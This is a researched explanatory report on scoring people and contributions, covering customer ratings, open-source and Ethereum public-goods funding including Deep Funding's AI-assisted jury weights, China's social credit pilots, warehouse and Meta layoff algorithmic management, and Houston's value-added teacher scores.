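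The study covered only male workers on one platform, and a two-point scale loses detail. Suppose one plumber satisfies 96% of customers and another 92%. After 50 jobs each, the first will have about two thumbs down and the second about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the five-star scale was not much more informative when most customers gave five stars. People who read ratings may also ignore some of the detail. *Aggregation processes in customer rating systems* cites evidence that they tend to treat four and five stars as equally positive, and one and two as equally negative.

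The switch probably didn't change customers' opinions of workers. A customer who would have given a non-white plumber four stars now presses the same button as one who would have given him five. The platform made pay fairer by removing the distinction between four and five stars, which customers had been using partly to express prejudice.

### Paying for contributions to a shared good

Customers rate services they have bought, but most open-source software is free to use. Several projects have therefore tried to score contributions to it and pay contributors accordingly.

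SourceCred applied a modified version of PageRank to a project's history. Each contribution was a node in a network and became more important when others linked to it. These scores, called "cred", determined how much "grain" each contributor received. Protocol Labs Research explains that contributors could keep or trade their grain. But links are easy to add, so friends could raise each other's scores, as Ivo and Jess did. A conversation that prevented a bad decision would add nothing to anyone's score if nobody linked to it. The public code has not changed since February 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

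Retroactive funding pays for work after people can see whether it was useful, on the theory that people agree more easily on what was useful than on what will be. Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, held its first round in 2021. According to *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021), 22 voters divided $1 million among 58 projects. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism’s Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2026) puts the total for four rounds at more than $100 million.

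*Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* describes how the organisers kept changing the rules. In the third round, voters had to decide how much to give each of more than 600 projects, and a project needed 17 votes to receive anything. Voters felt overwhelmed and found it hard to tell weak projects from good ones with little reputation. Borderline projects campaigned for votes. In the fourth round, people voted on metrics instead of projects, which they found much easier, but the metrics did not capture quality and did not work well for some of the newest kinds of software.

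The fifth round grouped voters by expertise and gave each group 20 to 30 projects. Voters later preferred the experts' choices to those of non-experts, but the payments were too equal. Many voters wanted to give every useful project something, and few wanted to give any project a lot. Suppose five voters award a large project 2%, 2%, 3%, 12% and 15% of the budget, and it receives the median, 3%. If its team had submitted the work as five small projects and each had received a median of 1.5%, the team would have got 7.5%. The rules therefore rewarded teams for splitting up their work, whether or not this made it more useful.

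Optimism paused the programme in January 2026 for at least 12 months, as L2BEAT's *Governance Review 81* reports. The Optimism Foundation's *Guide to Season 9* explains that letting the community allocate money no longer suited its business strategy. The pause isn't evidence that the method failed, but there is little evidence that it worked. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, still lists measuring outcomes as an unsolved problem after Ethereum's funding schemes have distributed more than $150 million.

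### Deep Funding

Deep Funding, which Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin inspired and helped fund, uses AI to extend a small number of human judgments. *Distilled Human Judgment*, by one of its organisers, compares it to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but time to mark only 100. Competing AI models grade all 1,000 without knowing which ones the teacher has marked. The model that comes closest to her grades on those 100 then sets the grades for the rest.

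Deep Funding divides credit among thousands of pieces of software that Ethereum relies on directly or indirectly. Models propose how much of the credit each one deserves. Human jurors look at a sample, two projects at a time, and say which is more valuable and by how much. Each project also has an "originality" score, the share of its credit that it keeps instead of passing on to the software it was built with. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update on a $350,000 round, gives the example of a project with a 10% share of the credit and an originality of 80%, which would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000.

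*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a loophole in the early contests that let people enter many models and win a prize for whichever happened to be accurate. The organisers therefore added a prediction market, in which traders bet on the weights that jurors would assign. If a project buys tokens that raise its own originality score to 100% and jurors later decide on 80%, each token bought for $1 pays out 80 cents. The loss deters cheating only if it exceeds the extra grant money, which requires other traders to bet heavily against the project. At the time of the update, the market for the $350,000 round had attracted $1,500 in trades.

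The jurors' answers were informative but inconsistent. *Deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) found that two jurors picked the same winner 89% of the time when comparing a varied set of software components, but only 63% of the time when comparing Ethereum's core projects. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The 89% and 63% figures come from just 28 and 60 pairs. Jurors who took longer did not seem to make better decisions.

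The jurors were worse at saying how much more valuable one project was than another. Allan Niemerg, who rebuilt the jurors' app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median answer was five times, but the weights that best fitted all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Combined with the other answers, this answer gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, and nobody knew whether the juror had intended that.

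Niemerg's new app showed jurors AI-written summaries and recommendations. When maintainers assessed the components their own software relied on, an AI had already filled in the weights, and the maintainers corrected perhaps four to seven of them. This saved them a lot of work but made their judgments less independent of AI. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* expected most jurors to edit only a few values, and so predicted their answers mainly from the suggested weights. A model could therefore do well by copying another model's suggestions, which jurors had been too busy to change.

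Another contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* cut their model's overall error against the jury's answers from about 0.36 to 0.33, mainly by setting the weights of minor projects to zero. If the organisers paid out on those weights, those projects would get nothing.

Expert jurors were also hard to recruit. Only about 20 of those recruited through the new app's public launch completed the whole process, and the best data came from sitting down with maintainers one at a time. Three people who were helping to run the round decided which judgments to accept. The operators planned to settle the bets and finalise the payments after Gitcoin, which was funding the round, completed its next set of grants.

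### Satisfaction and approval

A customer's rating measures their satisfaction with one transaction, but kindness, prejudice and unrelated concerns distort it. It can be a fair guide to contribution when the customer receives nearly all the benefit and can judge it, as when a cleaner cleans their flat. A drug dealer can get excellent ratings for reliable delivery, but the people his trade harms may never rate him. A doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold may get a bad rating from her patient, even though her decision helps keep the drugs effective for everyone else. Ride-hailing companies have removed drivers because of low ratings, even though passengers may blame a driver for the traffic.

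Ratings by peers measure what a community notices and approves of. Ethereum's developers are far better placed to judge a piece of software than a passenger is to judge a driver's contribution to society, but they judge the software's value to Ethereum, and they may all overlook the same dull component. An AI model that predicted their judgments perfectly would overlook it too. In notes also titled *Deep Funding*, a participant objects that there is no process for testing how good the weights are once they are set.

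Later events could test the ratings for some kinds of work. A home-services platform could check which repairs were still working a year later, and Ethereum's developers could record which components caused serious trouble when their maintainers stopped updating them. If highly rated plumbers' repairs failed as often as other plumbers' repairs, the platform would know that customers were rating something other than the quality of the repairs.

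## What did China's social credit pilots do?

China's social credit system is the best-known attempt by a government to score how good a citizen somebody is. The system is a large collection of policies that ministries, courts and local governments run separately, and only some cities have given residents points. There is no national score, although many people abroad picture an algorithm that watches 1.4 billion people and gives each of them a number. According to *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, the original plan did not include a national score either.

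### Four systems and a private score

Social credit began in the early 1990s with attempts to make lending easier, because many rural residents and small firms had no financial history for banks to check. The central bank now keeps credit records. *Social Credit System in China* (Kuo, 2024) treats these records as a separate subsystem from the tools officials use to enforce laws and political rules.

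Courts and government agencies also publish blacklists. The best-known blacklist is of people who have failed to comply with a court judgment, usually by not paying a debt they could afford to pay. They can lose the right to fly, take high-speed trains, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system* reports that by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked 17 million purchases of airline tickets and 5.4 million of high-speed rail tickets. A person is either on a blacklist or not, with no points involved. MERICS counted just over 700,000 people and companies on the blacklists of 28 model cities, equal to about 0.5% of the cities' combined population.

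Regulators grade companies' compliance separately for each subject. The tax authorities grade firms A, B, M, C or D, while customs officials sort them into three classes, according to a guide by the law firm CMS. Lin and Milhaupt note in *China's Corporate Social Credit System* that journalists and scholars have mostly written about the scoring of individuals, although companies have been the government's main concern.

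The points schemes for residents come closest to the popular picture of social credit. *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports such schemes in 19 of about 330 cities.

Sesame Credit, which people often confuse with the government's schemes, is a private product of Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. According to The Nation, a score above 650 could bring benefits such as waived deposits and discounts on hotels and car hire. The dating service Baihe promoted bachelors with the best scores. The government considered involving technology companies in the official system but left them out, partly because it feared a backlash.

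### Suining grades its residents

Suining, a county in the eastern province of Jiangsu, began scoring residents in January 2010. Economic growth there had slowed, and officials partly blamed local character, according to *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025), a dissertation on the history of social credit. A book by the county's Communist Party committee called the population "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious".

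Everyone started with 1,000 points. People lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy or selling counterfeit goods, 50 for theft or a traffic violation, and 100 for spreading false or libellous claims. Those with more than 970 points were rated A, and those with fewer than 600 were rated D. A single 35-point deduction was therefore enough to lose an A, but a resident with no other deductions would have needed nine traffic violations to fall to a D. SHINE's *County publicly rates its residents A-D* reported that only 24 people had a C or a D. An A or B was supposed to help people who applied for business licences, bank loans or school places.

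Before the pilot started, county officials consulted the public by going door to door, holding meetings and collecting 5,000 questionnaires, and they revised the plan 19 times. But in March they published the names, addresses and scores of residents with recorded acts, online and on the front page of the local newspaper. Global Voices' *China County Citizens Subject to Moral Appraisal* (2010) says the first list had 812 names.

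Officials were proud of the scheme and gave interviews about it to *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for investigations, which published a scathing article. Other Chinese journalists and academics also criticized the scheme. Some argued that a state should not enforce the kind of moral rules that a family might set for its members. Others compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese occupying forces had issued during the war. Critics also pointed out that few residents seemed to have heard of the scheme, despite the consultation.

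Knight found that the county then removed a handful of deductions but kept the scheme going, although English-language reports often claim that it shut the scheme down. He also found that the county would not tell the press which deductions it had removed. This may have spared officials more criticism, but it made the standard harder for outsiders to check. A later programme in the area labelled 565 villagers "trustworthy" and 38 "untrustworthy". The first group got access to a special line of credit from a local bank, free health checks and cheaper haircuts. Knight could not establish what happened to the second group.

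### Points in Rongcheng

Officials and foreign reporters held up the scheme in Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, as a model more often than any other. When the South China Morning Post visited in early 2019, every adult resident started with 1,000 points and held a grade between AAA and D. Residents could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways. They gained points for volunteering, giving blood, reporting counterfeit products or attracting investment to the city, and lost them for traffic offences, unpaid taxes, broken contracts and breaches of family planning rules.

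A resident rated AAA got free medical check-ups, 30 cubic metres of free water a year, 300 yuan (about $45) off the heating bill and easier terms on bank loans. A resident rated D could not receive government subsidies, apply for government jobs or bid for government contracts, and faced restrictions on borrowing.

In one village, Jiakuang Majia, ten "information gatherers" recorded what their neighbours did. One gatherer, Yang Qiuyun, walked around every day with pen and paper. She gave one man two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, and another 30 points for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan. Two villagers got ten points each for having a son serving with the army in Tibet. High scorers received extra rice, cooking oil and cash from the village committee.

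Those three entries imply a set of exchange rates. Villagers earned a point for four hours of work or 100 yuan in gifts, so an hour of labour counted the same as a gift of 25 yuan. Having a son serving in Tibet earned a villager as many points as 40 hours of labour, although the son was doing the serving. A villager who could afford to give a television could earn in an afternoon what would take a poorer neighbour 120 hours. The village committee might have defended these rates, but a points table sets them even if nobody has considered them.

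Rongcheng also deducted points from people who complained. Petitioning, in which citizens ask higher authorities for help after local officials have failed them, is legal in China and has a long history. Under rules the city issued in July 2018, petitioners lost 50 points for pleading their case near the site of a major government meeting. Anyone who petitioned in a "sensitive area" of Beijing dropped straight to a D rating. A man surnamed Gao sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's medical dispute, which had lasted two decades. The city deducted ten points for each of 95 repeated complaints he made in three weeks, a total of 950, and he also ended up with a D.

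Readers can't judge from the score whether Gao's complaint was justified. If the hospital had treated his mother badly, his persistence was admirable. Even if it had not, the officials who deducted his points belonged to the government he was asking others to overrule.

### A rulebook with 389 entries

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas examined the full 2019 rulebook of "Meritown", their pseudonym for a city of one million people that officials regard as a national model. They also interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. According to SCCEI's summary of their study, 124 of the 389 rules rewarded behaviour and 265 punished it.

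About two-thirds of the punishable acts were already offences under existing laws and regulations. For these acts, a high score mainly showed that someone had not been caught breaking the law. The rest were legal, but local officials could still punish people for them. Company heads could lose 50 points if their firms went bankrupt, and government employees could lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public.

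All these points went into one total, so good deeds could offset bad ones. A resident could earn 50 points for 300 hours of volunteering, the same number another lost for abusing a family member. The points system treated the two acts as equal and opposite, whereas a court would ask about intent and circumstances.

The designers listed 71 severe offences that good deeds could not offset and that lowered a person's grade at once. Someone with an AAA who was convicted of drunk driving dropped to a B, however many hours they had volunteered. Political offences were the largest group, at a quarter of the total, and 67% of them involved petitioning local government, so the rulebook was strict about complaints that officials had an interest in silencing.

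Meritown's officials could also change the weights quickly. During the COVID pandemic, they took ten points from people who didn't wear a mask and gave 100 to people who helped with disease control, the same number they gave for 600 hours of ordinary volunteering. The change may have been sensible, since emergencies can make some work more valuable, but it meant that a score of 1,100 in 2021 measured something different from a score of 1,100 in 2019.

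Opportunities to earn points were uneven too. By the researchers' count, rural residents faced 28% of the penalties and had 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. Government staff had more ways to reach the top grades than ordinary citizens, so a civil servant could finish several grades above a farmer who helped neighbours just as much. Ordinary citizens depended mostly on small rewards, such as two points for ten hours of volunteering.

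### Pens, calculators and spreadsheets

Jiakuang Majia used no AI. Yang added up the scores once a month on an old calculator, then put red stars next to villagers' names on a noticeboard. Her house was full of files, and she told the South China Morning Post that she no longer had time to farm. After a year, nobody in her part of the village had lost a point. She attributed this to the programme's emphasis on "positive energy", but she may also have been reluctant to penalise her neighbours.

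Yan's *Village testing China's social credit system* describes a more digital scheme in Yangqiao, a village in Zhejiang province. A dashboard in the village hall displayed each resident's score from 0 to 100, and a sign by every front door gave the household one to five stars for qualities such as tidiness, recycling and "family values". The village let people report on themselves, and one tea-shop owner had used stickers to upgrade his own sign to five stars.

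Larger cities were not much more advanced. MERICS found that many relied on Excel spreadsheets and the messaging app WeChat, and it calls social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring programmes. Some cities had planned to use more behavioural data. Suzhou, whose "Osmanthus Points" scheme scores people out of 200, considered penalising video gamers and letting taxi drivers see passengers' scores, but did neither.

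Cities had a reason to exaggerate their schemes, because the central government scored the cities too. Knight reports that the government's assessors encouraged points schemes when they ranked cities and chose models for others to follow. Many model cities announced that they had collected more than a billion pieces of information. MERICS examined this information and found at most one or two pieces of real credit data for each resident.

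The pilots are poor evidence of how an AI judge would perform, because they tested points tables that neighbours or local officials often filled in. They are still relevant to a government that wants to automate the work, because it would have to make the same decisions about which acts count and for how much.

### Who took part, and what did people think?

Few residents used the city schemes. MERICS gives figures for three cities:

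| City | Residents who activated an account | Approximate share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | 1,872,316 | 15% |
| Xiamen | 210,059 | 5% |
| Wuhu | 60,000 | 1.5% |

Even fewer used their accounts regularly. MERICS compares the schemes to airline loyalty programmes, with voluntary participation and only small rewards to lose, and says the central authorities had banned punishments for low scores. That description doesn't fit Meritown, where every adult had a score and people with a D faced police monitoring. Practice in a particular city could evidently differ greatly from the official rules.

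Surveys nevertheless found strong support for social credit. Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, reports high approval across all groups of respondents, especially among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. Of the 2,209 people surveyed in 2018, 80% approved and 1% disapproved, according to Good Authority, a political science website. In FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, Kostka adds that three-quarters thought Chinese society had a problem with trust and that social credit would be a good way to tackle it. Their hope is understandable after years of food safety scandals and fraud.

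It is less clear what respondents were approving of, because most of those who approved can't have been judging a city scheme from experience. According to MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular now*, more than 80% of respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, but only 7% said they were part of a local government pilot. Among the 43% who lived in a place with a pilot, the figure was 11%. Those people made up less than 5% of the whole sample, so roughly a third of the 7% lived somewhere with no pilot on the researchers' list.

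A later experiment, conducted in 2019, tested whether support for social credit depended on what people knew about it. Researchers randomly divided 750 students at three Chinese universities into a control group and three groups that received different information. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System* explains that some students read about its use for keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. Others read about its use for political repression. Kostka (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, reports that learning about repression significantly reduced support. The paper attributes much of the system's popularity to propaganda, censorship and the fact that few people see digital repression happen.

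The students attended elite universities, so the effect might be larger or smaller in the wider population. People in China may also hesitate to criticise the government in a survey. But random assignment makes it likely that the information caused the drop. If support falls when people hear about cases like Gao's, 80% support among people who haven't heard of them is weak evidence that they accept the whole system.

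It is harder to establish whether points made anyone behave better. Wang Shuhong, a senior employee at Rongcheng's main hospital, told the South China Morning Post that she drove more carefully because she now lost points for traffic offences as well as money. She had a particular reason to care, since public institutions there required an A from applicants for permanent jobs. A taxi driver in Rongcheng said the scheme had nothing to do with his life. To measure an effect, researchers would need to compare accidents or blood donations in Rongcheng with those in similar cities over the same years. Recorded volunteering would be a worse test, because public servants in Meritown had to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, and from 2020 they could earn them only by volunteering. They therefore had a reason to log hours whether or not they had become more generous.

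### Rewards for good citizens in Bologna

European officials have tried gentler versions. In 2022 the Italian city of Bologna announced a "smart citizen wallet", an app that would give residents points for recycling, taking public transport or saving energy, and let them exchange the points for discounts. Joining would be voluntary, and the city did not plan to deduct points. Italy's data protection authority opened an inquiry the same year out of concern about schemes that rewarded "virtuous" citizens.

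As designed, Bologna's wallet was more like the voluntary schemes in Xiamen and Hangzhou than like Rongcheng's grades. It didn't combine everything a person did into a judgement of their character, and residents who ignored it lost no public services. A city that wants more people to take the bus can reasonably reward them for riding, just as it might subsidise the fare.

Problems appear if the points start to stand for good citizenship in general. A nurse who drives home after the last bus would earn less than an office worker who lives beside a tram stop, though she might contribute far more to the city. Rewards can also become penalties without any change to the points, as happened in Meritown when civil servants needed a bonus to stay eligible for promotion. China's schemes helped prompt the EU's later ban on some forms of social scoring, and a European city would now have to consider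 whether the ban covers its scheme.

### China's rules since 2022

In recent years, the Chinese government has tried to make social credit more uniform, focusing mostly on companies. It published a draft law for comment in November 2022. In January 2026, NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed the law as not enacted, and CMS knew of no further progress as of April.

In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued 23 guidelines instead. Interesse explains in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* that officials may now impose a penalty only if a law or regulation provides for it, and that the penalty must be proportionate. If local governments obey, it will be harder for places like Meritown to invent offences. But the guidelines don't protect people penalised under an unjust law, and they also call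 for credit evaluations of professionals in fields such as finance, healthcare and education, and for new blacklists in areas such as property and internet services.

Companies also have a clearer process for removing violations from the public record. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* describes the rules, which have been in force since 1 April 2026. A serious violation stays on the record for one to three years, a general one for three months to a year, and a minor one for at most three months. After the minimum period, a company that has corrected the problem and met its obligations can apply for early removal. It should receive an answer through the official website within ten working days, or 20 in a complex case. A company that submits false documents gets a new entry that stays on the record for three years.

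The State Council's latest plan, dated 29 March 2026, comes closer to a single rating, but for companies rather than people. Backer (2026) translates it in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status*. Government departments will generally grade firms from A to D at least once a year, under published rules and with a right of appeal. A firm whose overall record is graded D can't get an A from its industry regulator. Ministries must also find and clean up, by the end of 2026, any company ratings by local authorities that don't follow national rules for the industry.

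A compliance grade for firms avoids some of the problems with giving residents points. It is meant to show how well a firm follows laws and regulations, which is narrower than how much good the firm does. An auditor can check the grade against the firm's tax filings and fines, but there are no similar records of whether a resident is a good neighbour.

### Adding AI to social rating

Chinese scholars and institutions are now discussing what AI could add to social rating. Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study in October 2026 on combining social rating with AI and predictive algorithms. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarises a South China Morning Post report on the study. Lin argues that AI could help governments assess risks and find people who need support. He cites a platform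 in Anhui province that combines different agencies' data to identify low-income people who may qualify for help.

Lin also warns that poor data or a badly designed model could lead to unfair treatment, and that detailed profiles could turn a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. A rating might affect how hospitals, lenders and government programmes treat someone even if it doesn't change their legal rights. The same concern arose with SCHUFA's credit scores in Germany. Lin's study is a legal analysis, so it does not measure how accurate such ratings would be.

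China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent from Guizhou Normal University for a system that would use OpenAI's GPT models to predict "social governance incidents" from data including reports of people's personality traits and "long-term emotional states". This is surveillance rather than a scheme that awards points for good deeds, and the patent doesn't show that anyone has built the system. MERICS also found that China's security programmes had adopted AI and large-scale data analysis much faster than social credit had.

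Automation would remove one practical limit on the village schemes. Yang could record only what she saw or heard about on her daily walk, and the work took up all the time she had once spent farming. A language model could read every resident's messages and complaints for far less money. Residents would also no longer be marked down by a neighbor.

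## What happens when software ranks workers?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or dismiss workers. Yang Qiuyun had to walk around her village to find out what her neighbours had done, but employers often already have records of what their staff did, because the scanners, phones and laptops they work through log each action. The program that gives someone their next task may also store the records used to decide whether they keep their job.

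### How a warehouse calculates a rate

A picker in a warehouse fetches items from the shelves, and a handheld scanner logs the time of each one. The simplest performance score is the picker's rate:

rate = items picked ÷ hours on task

Suppose Rosa picks 880 items in a ten-hour shift. She takes an hour of breaks, and her scanner is broken for another hour. If the software leaves out both hours, her rate is 110 items an hour. If it leaves out only the breaks, her rate is about 98. If the target is 100, whether she meets it depends on how someone classified the hour her scanner was broken.

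The employer also has to choose the target. Everyone can meet a fixed target, at least in principle, but some employers compare workers with their peers instead. A warehouse that warns the slowest 5% of its 1,000 pickers each week will issue 50 warnings every time, even if all 1,000 are working faster than they did last year.

Finally, suppose the warehouse dismisses anyone who gets six warnings in a year of 50 working weeks. Suppose also that all 1,000 pickers are equally good, and that luck, such as who gets heavy items or distant shelves, determines who is slowest in any week. The average picker will get 2.5 warnings, but about 38 pickers will get six or more. The warehouse would dismiss them for poor performance although they were no worse than anyone else. Luck won't even out over a longer period if the same people always work in the aisle with the bulky goods.

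*How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) reported on documents from a labour dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. A lawyer for the company wrote that its software tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". The warehouse dismissed roughly 300 people for low productivity in just over a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the software. Whether human review is genuine also matters in Dutch rulings on Uber's dismissal of drivers and under the EU's Platform Work Directive.

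The scanners can record more than speed. France's data protection authority, CNIL, described three other indicators in a decision on Amazon's French warehouses announced in January 2024. One flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, which might mean they were being careless. The other two recorded pauses of one to ten minutes and of ten minutes or more. A pause looks the same in the log whether the worker was resting, showing a new colleague where to find something or clearing up broken glass.

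Software that manages people is now common outside warehouses. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures include simple scheduling programs, so software that ranks staff or chooses whom to dismiss will be much less common. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter said it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a mistake, and a similar share had trouble following the tools' logic.

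### What Meta's employees alleged

Office work produces fewer countable units than picking does, so software that scores it relies on more indirect signs of productivity. A lawsuit over layoffs at Meta concerns such scores. The company announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and told the people affected in May. On 13 July, 26 of them sued anonymously in a federal court in California.

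The plaintiffs allege that Meta "did not assemble the termination list through the considered judgment of managers", as Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes from the complaint. They claim that it used several internal AI systems to score, rank and select people. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the systems they name:

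- Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model
- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and email
- dashboards of how many tokens each employee used (tokens are the chunks of text that a language model processes, so the count shows how much someone uses AI)
- performance reviews written or scored with AI's help.

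All 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave, or had requested or received adjustments for a disability. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Employees Say AI-Driven Layoff Picks Hit Workers* (2026), eight were women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four were men who had taken parental leave. The plaintiffs argue that people on leave could not earn many of the scores, and that Meta didn't pause the systems or adjust the results. They also argue that the process harmed women more because women take more leave for pregnancy and caregiving. American law can treat a neutral-looking criterion as discriminatory if it has this effect and the job doesn't require it.

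One plaintiff instead says that a manager warned him he would be selected for the layoffs if he took medical leave. If that happened, a person penalised him for taking leave, and that person would have been at fault even if Meta had no scoring software.

### Meta's answer and the judge's ruling

Meta denies the allegations. Linh Doan, a human resources director, said in a sworn declaration that business leaders chose whom to lay off and that AI made none of the decisions. According to Sellers, the criteria she gave were job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan also said that Meta did not select any of the plaintiffs because of leave or disability.

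The plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process in which each employee brings a separate claim. They went to court only to keep their jobs in the meantime. Judge William Orrick refused them an emergency order on 17 July. He found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", but not that they were likely to win. They couldn't show how Meta had used AI because, in the ruling's words, they "were not in the rooms where it happened" (quoted in *Wave of the Future*, 2026). According to Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...* (2026), Orrick said that without evidence to rebut Meta's account, he had to take the company at its word. He did not decide whether AI scores had influenced the list.

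The plaintiffs also had to show harm that nobody could repair later. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* explains that Orrick thought an arbitrator could compensate them for lost insurance, leave and shares. He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored work visas, who would have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country. He ordered Meta to explain why it had selected them, and Doan filed another sworn declaration on 23 July, according to CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions*.

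At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order either, because the evidence still didn't persuade him that they would probably win. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick thought their claims were better suited to arbitration, where they can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. But arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer not involved in the case, told Wiessner that even an employee who proved that a system discriminated couldn't share that with colleagues.

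Meta's statement that people made the decisions doesn't fully answer the allegations, because Meta listed past performance ratings among its criteria. The plaintiffs say reviews depended partly on how much employees used AI. If that is true, a manager could have chosen every name personally and still have relied on a score that fell during someone's leave. Meta denies basing reviews or layoffs on AI usage. To find out who is right, an auditor would need to see how Meta produced the ratings as well as who approved the final list.

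### How leave lowers a score

Dividing each person's total by the days they worked is often not enough to allow for absence. Suppose a company is adopting AI quickly, and its typical employee makes 10 requests a day to an AI assistant in the first quarter, 20 in the second, 40 in the third and 80 in the fourth. Each quarter has 60 working days. Ines works all year. Jonas uses AI exactly as much as she does until the end of June, then takes six months of parental leave.

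| | Ines | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the year | 9,000 | 1,800 |
| Requests per day worked | 37.5 | 15 |
| Requests per day worked, January to June | 15 | 15 |

Jonas's annual total is a fifth of hers. Dividing by days worked raises his score to only 40% of hers, because he was away when everyone's use was highest. Their scores are equal only when the employer compares them over the days both were at work.

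Even this comparison would be unfair if Jonas had come back for the last few weeks of the year. He would have had to learn tools that his colleagues had been using for months, so his score would have been low at first for reasons unrelated to his ability. Correcting for absence also doesn't help someone who is at work every day but types slowly because of a disability. The employer would have to change the target or, better, measure something that matters more to the job than typing.

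### Houston's teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, used a more sophisticated score. It estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results with a value-added model called EVAAS. A value-added model predicts pupils' results from their earlier ones, then compares the prediction with their actual results. If a class is predicted to average 70 and averages 73, the teacher's estimated effect is +3. Statisticians can examine the assumptions of EVAAS in its published documentation.

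Some of that 3 will be luck. If each pupil's result typically varies by 10 points for reasons that have nothing to do with the teacher, the average for 25 pupils will typically vary by 10/√25 = 2 points. EVAAS allows for this by dividing the estimated effect by its standard error:

index = estimated effect ÷ standard error = 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5

Teachers with an index between −1 and 1 count as no different from average. Those above 1 count as above average and those above 2 as well above average, with matching cut-offs below zero. If next year's class is unlucky and averages 69.5 against the same prediction, the teacher's index falls from 1.5 to −0.25, and her rating drops from above average to average even though she taught no worse.

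Noise alone can push teachers past the cut-offs. Even if every teacher in a district were exactly average, about 16% would score above 1 in any year and another 16% below −1, including about 2% below −2, the bottom category. Using several years of results helps, but Schochet and Chiang (2010) calculated in *Error Rates in Measuring Teacher and School Performance Based on Student Test Score Gains* that even with three years of data, a typical value-added system would misclassify about a quarter of teachers.

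A teacher's score could also depend on which test the pupils took. *Can Teachers Be Evaluated by Their Students' Test Scores?* (Corcoran, 2010) compared Houston teachers' scores based on two different reading tests. More than 15% of the teachers in the lowest of five groups on the state's test were in one of the top two groups on the other.

Value-added scores do contain useful information, however. In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014) linked school records to tax data and found that pupils assigned to teachers with high value-added scores were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. This is strong evidence that the scores reflect real differences in teaching when averaged over thousands of classrooms. It gives much less support to dismissing a particular teacher, because an average doesn't show how accurate any one teacher's score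 is.

Several teachers and their union sued the Houston district in 2014. In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, rejected their argument that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the constitutional test is loose and governments may use imprecise tools. But he allowed a trial on their claim that the district could take away teachers' jobs without due process, meaning a fair chance to contest the reasons.

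Teachers could read published documentation of the method, but they could not check whether their own scores were correct, because SAS, the company that makes EVAAS, treated its code as a trade secret. The district admitted that data-entry errors and faults in the code could cause mistakes. It told teachers that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores.

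The case settled before trial that October. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

### More code, and how much more software?

Programmers are an obvious group to score because they leave unusually complete records of their work. But AI has recently made some of those records much easier to produce, and two studies from 2026 show how much activity can differ from results.

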